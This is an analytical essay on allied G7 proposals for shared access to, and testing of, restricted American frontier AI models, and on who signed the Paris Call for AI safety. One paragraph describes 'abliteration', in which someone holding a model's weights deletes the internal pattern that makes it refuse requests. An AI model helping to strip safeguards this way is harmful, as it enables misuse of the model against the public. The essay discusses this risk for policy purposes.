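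The allies could also build a model together. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several Canadian and European institutes, in which countries would pool computing power, data and talent. They would need American-designed chips to train the model, but not American permission to use it. Such a project would take years, but the threat of it might help them get better terms from the United States in the meantime.

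| Proposal | Supporters | What members would share | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | Discussed by G7 leaders | Use of American models for cyber defence | Probably the US government |
| US-led coalition | Amodei and Hassabis | Rules and standards | Probably the US government |
| International forum | Altman | Tests of models | Not specified |
| Platform of democracies | Macron | Standards and information on cyber risks | Members jointly |
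| Technology stability board | Canada | Standards and monitoring, if it follows the financial model | National regulators |
| Joint development | Bengio and several institutes | Computing power, data and talent | Members jointly |

Only the first and last proposals would directly give a hospital in an allied country a model to use, so a country could join all the others and still lack access.

### The American refusal

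In May the digital ministers promised only to start discussing how to compare their assessments of AI risks. France then tried to set up a permanent group to do the work. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for the high-level group, which would have tested advanced models and shared information about risks and incidents.

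Little is publicly known about the September meeting. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) calls the October meeting the ministers' first since May, so the September one may have been informal.

France published the conclusions of the online meeting of 20 October only as a chair's statement, which listed the high-level group as an option. Jiji Press's report makes the meeting sound fairly successful. The ministers discussed how to report and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. Japan had an immediate interest in this because break-ins to its companies' computer systems had risen sharply, and the misuse of AI was thought to be one cause.

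In early November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that her efforts had failed. She said the United States preferred its own approach, would not join a statement with the other six, and had asked them to wait for the results of its assessment. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the French proposal was vaguely defined and risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together the American government and industry.

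The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, because the G7 already has a Cyber Expert Group, a Cybersecurity Working Group and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, and a fourth body could easily duplicate their work. But testing models and sharing incident reports are fairly specific tasks, and a government that finds the mandate too vague can propose a tighter one. The Super Intelligence Force is no substitute, because an American body has no obvious duty to warn Japan about an incident. Asking the other members to wait would be more reasonable if the American assessment had a public end date.

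The United States appears willing to describe the dangers of frontier AI in joint texts with its G7 allies, but not to join a body that would test American models. The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint statement that covered frontier AI. According to Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb*, an Azerbaijani news report, they warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and other crimes.

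Le Hénanff said France would return to the talks in December and meanwhile pursue the work in Europe with INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and safety, and Inria, a public research institute. By early December there was no public sign that the digital ministers had met again, though the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) hosted the G7 competition summit in Paris on 4 December. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, so the French proposal has little chance that year unless the US government adopts it.

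### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron had more success with a looser group. On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

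Official lists differ on who did. The Prime Minister of Canada published one on the day of the meeting, noting that it was being updated. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, gives a different one.

| | Canada's list | The Netherlands' list |
|---|---|---|
| G7 governments | Canada, France | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Other governments | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | The same four and Sierra Leone |
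| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs | The same companies except Sakana AI |

Canada's text calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which suggests that Canada posted an earlier draft, possibly with an earlier list of signatories. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have signed later.

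But the Dutch list could also be wrong. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) names the countries whose leaders attended. Adding France gives exactly the nine countries on the Dutch list, so an official may have confused attending with signing. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. In Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Finland's president confirms his country's support for the declaration, while the British and Japanese leaders only describe their contributions to the discussion. Canada and France certainly signed, but the evidence for Britain and Japan is too mixed to rely on.

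### What the signatories promised

The governments, companies and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to loss of control and to misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, a British and a French institute could compare their findings without first working out how each ran its tests.

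Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up ways of shutting down models "within their control". That qualification matters for Mistral, which can shut down the models it hosts but not the copies people have downloaded. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and accepted that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

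Open weights come up mainly in connection with "abliteration", in which someone who has a model's weights removes its safeguards by finding and deleting the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests. Developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they did not agree on how to do both.

The promise on independent testing has conditions that weaken it. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If INESIA asked Anthropic for an unreleased model and the White House asked Anthropic to wait, Anthropic could refuse INESIA without clearly breaking its promise.

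Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's communiqué had no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no penalties for breaking them. BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China.

These criticisms are fair, but the Paris Call got OpenAI and Anthropic to publicly accept the principle of independent evaluation, which the G7 ministers had not done. The two companies accepted it while their own government stayed out. Their customers and critics can now hold them to that principle, and the standard format would make a company's missing results more obvious.

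Even the governments at the meeting showed limited support for uniform rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise and wanted AI to be a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes China and Russia, so it might help with reporting incidents but is a poor place to arrange access to restricted American models.

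### What a club of allies would offer each side

In a club of allies, the United States would give approved countries reliable access to restricted models if they met agreed security conditions. The allies would mainly gain time to repair their systems before attackers get similar models.

The benefits to the United States would be less direct. American banks are safer if the European banks they trade with are harder to attack, and American developers would keep customers who might otherwise switch to Chinese open models. The German government also knows better than the US Commerce Department which German hospitals are careful and which companies are fronts, so it could do much of the vetting. In return for access, Washington could ask its allies to tighten their own controls on exports to China.

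The obvious cost is that more users mean more chances of misuse. If each of *n* approved organisations has the same independent chance *q* of letting the model fall into the wrong hands in a given year, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, a programme with 200 members has an 18% chance of at least one failure that year, and a programme with 1,000 members has a 63% chance. American officials therefore have a reason to keep the list of members short.

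This calculation supports limiting how many organisations get access more than it supports limiting their nationality, because a careless American utility adds as much risk as a careless Italian one. A failure is also less serious with hosted access than with stolen weights, because the developer can close a misused account. A club could start with a few hundred important organisations across its members, and admit more as open models caught up and access became less dangerous.

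### Whether an American promise would last

Allies cannot count on any promise of access being permanent. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 named 18 close allies and partners, including every other G7 member, that could buy advanced American chips largely without limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. This did the allies little harm, because the rule had mostly restricted other countries, but it shows how quickly a new administration can abandon a list of favoured partners.

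A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, but it could still leave the president emergency powers. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have pulled out of treaties on their own, as Trump did with the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Negotiating a treaty could also take longer than the useful life of the models it covered.

A promise of access can hold without legal force if breaking it would do a government more harm than keeping it. Allies could increase that harm by making their cooperation on export controls depend on access. But most of the harm would come slowly, so an official worried about an imminent cyberattack may still restrict access and accept a later dispute with a country such as Germany.

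A guarantee of notice would be easier to get than a guarantee of access. The United States could promise approved allies at least 90 days' warning before cutting them off, except for individual users it suspects of wrongdoing. In that time, an organisation could fix half its remaining flaws, at the rate of repair assumed earlier, and move its most urgent work to a backup model. A later government could break this promise too, but it would have less excuse because the promise already makes an exception for suspects.

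The most reliable protection would be a copy of the weights held in an allied country under its government's control. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably resist this strongly, and their objection would be reasonable, because each additional copy is another target for thieves. A notice period backed by open-weight models would give allies much of the benefit at far less risk.

### Whether shared testing requires shared access

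A few dozen specialists can test a model, but protecting a country with it requires hundreds of organisations to use it. The United States could therefore let allied institutes test a restricted model while keeping it from allied companies. Germany would then learn how dangerous the model was, but this would not help a German hospital find flaws in its own software.

Governments could share only their testing methods, so that each institute runs the same test on whatever models it can get. They could also share results, in which case the other six would rely on CAISI, the American testing body, to test the best American models. Neither arrangement requires the United States to give foreigners access to its models.

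Relying on CAISI would require trust, though the allies could check some of its work. INESIA could download an open-weight model, run CAISI's test on it and compare the scores. Matching scores would be good evidence that CAISI runs its tests competently, but not that it would publish an embarrassing result about an American model just before the model's release.

The need for more test runs is a weak reason to give several institutes access, because one institute could do the extra runs itself. Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. If four institutes had each made ten attempts and 12 of the 40 had succeeded, the range would have narrowed to about 17% to 47%. UK AISI could have made the extra 30 attempts for less than $13,000, even if each had cost five times the $85 it gave as the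 cost of one attempt with Opus 4.6.

Having several institutes is useful mainly because they think of different tests and answer to different governments. One may look for a weakness that another missed, or publish a finding that another would rather keep quiet. This works only if they can all test the model itself, preferably before release and with the safeguards off.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The United States has classified the benchmark it uses to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, so it could share the benchmark only with governments it trusts with classified information. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not. The testing group that Washington could most easily accept would therefore be smaller than the G7 and would exclude the country that proposed the idea.
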